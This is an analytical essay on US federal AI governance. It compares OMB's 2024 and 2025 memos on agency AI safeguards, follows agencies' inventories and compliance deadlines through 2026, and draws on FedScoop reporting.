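FedScoop's award submission, Azbee Awards' *Government's adoption of AI*, attributes a White House offer of an interview about fixing the inventories to the publication's "dogged coverage". The reporting may well have helped prompt OMB to act, but OMB also had other reasons. Congress had by then written the inventories into law, and GAO had been working on its audit since April 2022.

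OMB's August 2024 instructions addressed several of the faults. Agencies now had to fill in a standard, largely multiple-choice form. They had to include a use when in doubt and could not withhold one to avoid embarrassment. They also had to keep retired uses on the list, marked as retired, although they could still remove entries that no longer met the criteria for inclusion. Alder reported in FedScoop's *White House releases final guidance for 2024 AI use case inventories* (2024) that OMB had also dropped a proposed exception for off-the-shelf products doing routine office tasks.

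### What agencies reported that December

Heilweil does not appear to have written about the deadline itself. Her FedScoop author page lists stories from around that time on subjects such as OpenAI's government work and an aviation safety tool. Information about the results comes mainly from the government's own summaries.

By 16 December agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses of AI, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. They identified 227 of these as affecting rights or safety, and OMB granted extensions for 206. The council wrote that agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for reducing emerging risks and for impact assessments. In deciding on extensions, OMB considered whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical government work.

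The 206 extensions and the 227 uses affecting rights or safety cannot cover the same set of uses, so dividing one by the other, which gives 91%, does not show the share that received extra time. Homeland Security accounted for at least 34 of the 227 uses but received only five extensions, which would leave 201 extensions for at most 193 other uses. The most likely explanation is that the Justice Department's inventory arrived late. By 23 January 2025 the total had risen to 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, with 351 affecting rights or safety, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. That is 124 more than the earlier 227, exactly the number that Justice reported. If the 206 extensions already included Justice's, dividing by 351 gives a fairer figure of 59%.

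Even 59% is hard to reconcile with the account of the federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), who wrote in *AI in Action* that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases". She also reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses affecting rights or safety and independent evaluations for more than 70%, so many of the extensions must have gone to agencies that had done part of the work. Agencies made slower progress on the safeguards that people would notice most. Fewer than half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out, though some of the rest may have been exempt from the opt-out rule.

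Martorana also wrote that agencies had more than doubled their AI use since 2023. The inventories had grown, but partly because OMB had changed the instructions, so it is uncertain how much actual use grew.

Veterans Affairs and Justice together reported 269 of the 351 uses affecting rights or safety, more than three-quarters. Health and Human Services reported four among its 271 uses, and Interior none among its 180. Much of the AI at those two departments may have been administrative or scientific. The totals do not show how much of the difference came from the kinds of software agencies used and how much from the way each agency read the definitions.

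Homeland Security published the clearest account of its decisions. It had 39 uses affecting rights or safety, 29 of them already deployed, according to DHS (2024). Twenty-four of the deployed uses met the requirements, the other five had extensions, and the department had issued no waivers. Roughly half of the 29 involved capturing or recognizing faces, according to FedScoop's *Department of Homeland Security reveals nearly 160 ways it’s using AI*. The department needed no waivers partly because Hysen, its CAIO, had exempted 27 uses on OMB's lists from the rules by determining that they did not meet the definitions. Some of those decisions may have been right, but the department was judging its own systems. That February, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had found that the department did not verify whether its inventory characterized each use correctly.

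The CIO Council's summary doesn't count the AI systems that agencies switched off, which would be the most direct sign that the deadline had an effect. The advocacy group Just Futures Law wrote in Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's* that Homeland Security shut down "a handful of key AI programs" by the end of 2024, including one that analyzed the text of asylum applications. The timing fits the order to comply or stop, but agencies also close programs because they cost too much or don't work.

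## The 2025 rescission and the Trump administration's replacement rules

Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day in office, seven weeks after the December 2024 deadline. OMB's rules for the government's own AI stayed in effect for about ten more weeks.

### What still bound agencies that winter

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked many of Biden's orders, including the one on AI (Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO*, 2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt with what agencies had already done under Biden's AI order. It required three White House advisers, including David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to identify any of those actions that hindered a new policy of American AI dominance. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and provide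 all available exemptions until they had finished (Federal Register, 2025). OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on buying AI "as necessary" (Mintz, 2025).

Neither order cancelled M-24-10, so an agency that used rights-impacting AI without the safeguards, and without an extension or waiver, was still breaking OMB's rules in February 2025. But Executive Order 14148 had also revoked Biden's orders on racial equity, and M-24-10 took its definition of algorithmic discrimination from one of them, as Friedler and Selbst point out. A CAIO would have taken a risk by switching off a popular system that month for failing a test of equity.

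Other duties were more secure. Congress had written the AI inventories into law, and Trump had no reason to revoke his own 2020 order. The CAIO post was less secure because it came from Biden's order and OMB's memo, and the bill to write it into law had not passed. A contributor to FedScoop argued in *Chief AI officers must be preserved in the Trump administration* that the new administration "would be wise" to keep the officers.

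OMB issued M-25-21, its replacement for M-24-10, on 3 April, ten days late, and told each agency to retain or designate a chief AI officer within 60 days. Alder noted in FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* that much of the new memo resembled the old one. Heilweil's FedScoop author page lists a story on internal White House guidance about AI reporting, as well as stories on government use of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and on DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting group.

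### The two memos compared

OMB merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, high-impact AI. A use belongs in it if the output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programs
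- access to critical government services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

Software that assesses asylum seekers and software that controls a dam now fall under the same rules.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting, with 14 presumed purposes each | High-impact, with 15 presumed purposes |
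| Who can decide that a presumed use does not count | Only the CAIO, who must tell OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official", who must notify the CAIO in writing |
| Required practices | Nine for both categories, and six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven for all high-impact AI |
| Waivers | CAIO only, on a written risk assessment, with a public summary | The same |
| Other relief | OMB extensions of up to a year; exclusions for purchasing decisions and controlled tests | No extensions; an exemption for limited pilots that the CAIO certifies |
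| Role of the CAIO | 21 duties; at least grade GS-15 at smaller agencies | Ten duties; at least GS-14 at smaller agencies |
| Public reporting | Inventory, compliance plan, summaries of determinations and waivers, and totals for uses left off the inventory | Inventory, compliance plan, and summaries of determinations and waivers |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The list of presumed purposes is shorter partly because many of its entries combine several uses. Friedler and Selbst judge that the two memos cover largely the same AI. OMB did drop some purposes, including protecting voting infrastructure, detecting cheating by students and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. Such a use can still meet the general definition, but someone at the agency now has to recognize that without the list as a prompt.

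The seven practices are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Independent review remains as part of the impact assessment. Appeals now apply to every high-impact use "when appropriate", whereas the old rule covered only rights-impacting AI. The assessment must also include a cost analysis and the signature of whoever accepts the risk. The signature is an improvement because it gives an auditor or a reporter a person to ask. But OMB dropped the old instruction not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks.

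OMB also stopped requiring agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and to offer an opt-out where practicable. The loss of the opt-out looks odd beside the exemption for pilot programs, which requires that people be able to opt in and out when possible. Pilots must also be "of limited scale and duration", which OMB did not define. Under these rules, a traveler might be able to refuse an airport camera during a trial but not after the Transportation Security Administration adopted it permanently. The agency could still offer a choice as its own policy.

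The most consequential change may be that an official other than the CAIO can now decide that a presumed use is harmless. OMB also encourages agencies to let the people accountable for a program's results assess and accept its risks. The person who most wants the software may therefore decide that the safeguards don't apply, although the CAIO can overrule that decision. M-25-21 is also inconsistent about how agencies must report these decisions to OMB. Its body requires CAIOs to provide them on request, but its closing table of deadlines lists them among the items agencies must report directly.

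The new deadline was generous. An agency with the longest possible extension under M-24-10 would have had to comply by 1 December 2025, and it gained four more months. An agency that had simply missed the old deadline gained a year from the date of the new memo. OMB also asked every agency to write a generative AI policy within 270 days, but still left the terms to each agency. Most large civilian agencies had begun to work out their own policies by early 2024.

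### Continuity, and for whom

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) presents the new rules as reinforcing the old ones. Agencies kept their chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories, so what they had spent on hiring experts and setting up reviews was not wasted.

Friedler and Selbst trace this continuity to the memos' shared sources. From about 2014, civil rights groups, academics and officials had studied the harm that data-driven systems can do. The Biden White House drew on their work for its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, and sentences from the Blueprint on testing AI in real-world conditions reappeared in M-24-10. OMB reused some of the 2024 wording in the 2025 memo. For instance, both memos tell an agency that cannot see a vendor's code to try "querying the AI service and observing the outputs". Both also draw on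 Trump's 2020 order, whose principles Congress told OMB to take into account.

Some of the people also stayed the same. Lynne Parker, who had complained to Heilweil about the inventories, worked in the White House science office under Trump, then Biden, then Trump again. Friedler and Selbst mention such careers but put more weight on a structural explanation, which is that any government of this size needs a document to turn broad principles into instructions. That explains why there is a memo, but it is a weaker explanation of why the Trump administration kept this one's design. Canada, their own example, has an alternative in which agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and a higher score brings stricter requirements. The existing statutes and the labor of starting again probably did more to preserve the American version.

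Their account of what changed is more worrying. M-25-21 is about a third shorter than M-24-10, and it is often hard to tell whether OMB cut a passage to save words or to change the policy. The change on discrimination is clearer, since the words "equity" and "bias" are gone. Suppose that a face-matching system unintentionally fails more often for one ethnic group. M-24-10 required the agency to deal with disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias". M-25-21 requires monitoring for effects that may violate civil rights laws, and "appropriate mitigations". Trump has since declared in Executive Order 14281 that disparate-impact liability, which covers unintended disparities like this one, is unconstitutional. Friedler and Selbst say this misstates current law, but an official who follows the president's view could still conclude that no mitigation is required.

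*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, likewise finds that protection has moved from preventing discrimination toward appeals after the event. The critics are right on this point, and the continuity Brookings emphasizes describes how agencies run AI programs more than how those programs affect people. An official who runs an AI program will recognize nearly everything in M-25-21, but someone whose benefits claim an algorithm has flagged has lost the promise of notice and of an opt-out. Many agencies had never delivered the opt-out.

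Both commentaries mistake waiver provisions that OMB had already included in M-24-10 for changes. Langevin writes that the new test, which allows a waiver if a safeguard would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, is more permissive than Biden's, and Brookings treats the public disclosure of waivers as new.

Langevin also argues that because OMB has left agencies to build their own procedures, well-funded agencies will build good ones and the rest will struggle. She compares agencies' compliance plans, most of which were published in September and October 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA) had a dedicated AI safety team and sent waiver requests to a senior board as well as to its CAIO. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was still working out its process. Desouza (2026),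 also writing for Brookings, agrees that the administration's focus on faster adoption may produce uneven results.

Langevin acknowledges that results were uneven under Biden's rules too. Agencies differed enormously in how much of their AI they classed as risky. They have also been slow under both presidents to act on auditors' advice. GAO made 35 recommendations on AI in December 2023, and agencies had carried out four by July 2025.

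Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Alder that the framework was encouraging on paper but that DOGE, which reportedly planned to use AI, might not follow it. OMB did not immediately respond when FedScoop asked how the memo would apply to DOGE.

### A title without an announcement

In mid-2025 Heilweil reported for FedScoop that Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was using the title of federal chief AI officer. This was good evidence that he considered the job his, but not of who had given it to him or what powers it carried. The administration had made no formal announcement, and M-25-21 did not answer these questions because it creates CAIOs only within agencies. Its only government-wide provision for them is a council of CAIOs, which OMB's director or a senior official the director designates will chair.

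Information about that council was also hard to find. OMB had to convene it by early July 2025, and the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July named it the main venue for coordinating AI adoption. But MeriTalk searched for its status, functions and membership and found nothing. Heilweil's report had given Barbaccia's additional title correctly, but official confirmation was missing until OMB later told MeriTalk that he had received the post.

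The council's own pages are still slightly inconsistent about his role. The CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members* names the federal chief AI officer as chair but lists Barbaccia only as chief information officer, while the CAIO Council's *About CAIOC* names the chief information officer as chair. The discrepancy makes no practical difference for now because Barbaccia holds both posts, but it would matter if a later president split them.

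The membership page lists agencies but not their officers. The Biden administration had released the names, but that public list disappeared, so reporters again had to assemble by hand a list the government already had. Alder's 2025 roster for FedScoop identified 17 officials, seven fewer than the 24 named in May 2024. The difference does not prove that seven posts were empty, because agencies still had to report their CAIO only to OMB.

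### The deadline of April 2026

FedScoop used its earlier method again when the new deadline arrived. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, it asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply by 3 April 2026, then checked their answers against the inventories.

Veterans Affairs documented the most compliance work. It had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include software that helps to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also retired four others or returned them to a pre-deployment stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued uses that fell short, and NASA said it had removed its own. This is better evidence that a deadline can get agencies to stop using AI tools than anything in the government's summary of the 2024 results.

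Other answers did not quite match the agencies' records. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an incomplete independent review and unfinished monitoring procedures. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, yet it had retired a high-impact use that it had listed as a pilot earlier in the year. Its other two high-impact uses had no information about an appeals process. GSA reported no terminations for non-compliance, which is hard to assess because its inventory did not sort uses by risk.

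Some agencies instead reclassified AI uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The Energy Department did this for two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anybody's rights. But both agencies made them around the time the safeguards were due, and the classification is a weak protection if agencies can change it without outsiders seeing their reasoning.

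Waivers were rare. One was for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department had classified the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it did not need a waiver.

The departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Commerce and Transportation also had not replied to FedScoop's questions about ChatGPT in 2024. The silence of Justice and Homeland Security is more serious because they accounted for over 40% of the uses that agencies reported as affecting rights or safety in the 2024 inventories. Homeland Security's current uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph a person and search a database for a biometric match.

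An agency with a missing inventory may still have had the safeguards in place. M-25-21 required agencies to document their practices by the deadline and be ready to report them to OMB, which they could have done privately. But by the same date, they also had to publish summaries of their determinations and waivers, or state publicly that they had none.

Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since everyone had known the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries counted from March 2024, when OMB first issued rules much like these. The list of late departments is also hard to reconcile with Langevin's argument about capacity, because all five are large and she had singled out Homeland Security for its established governance and detailed inventories. Small agencies may have done worse still,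 but FedScoop sent questions to only 28 agencies, so its story provides little evidence about them.

By July 2026, Homeland Security had published an updated inventory. Transportation's renamed inventory is in the federal data catalog, but the listing does not show whether the department has finished its safeguards. Agencies must publish their next compliance plans in September 2027.
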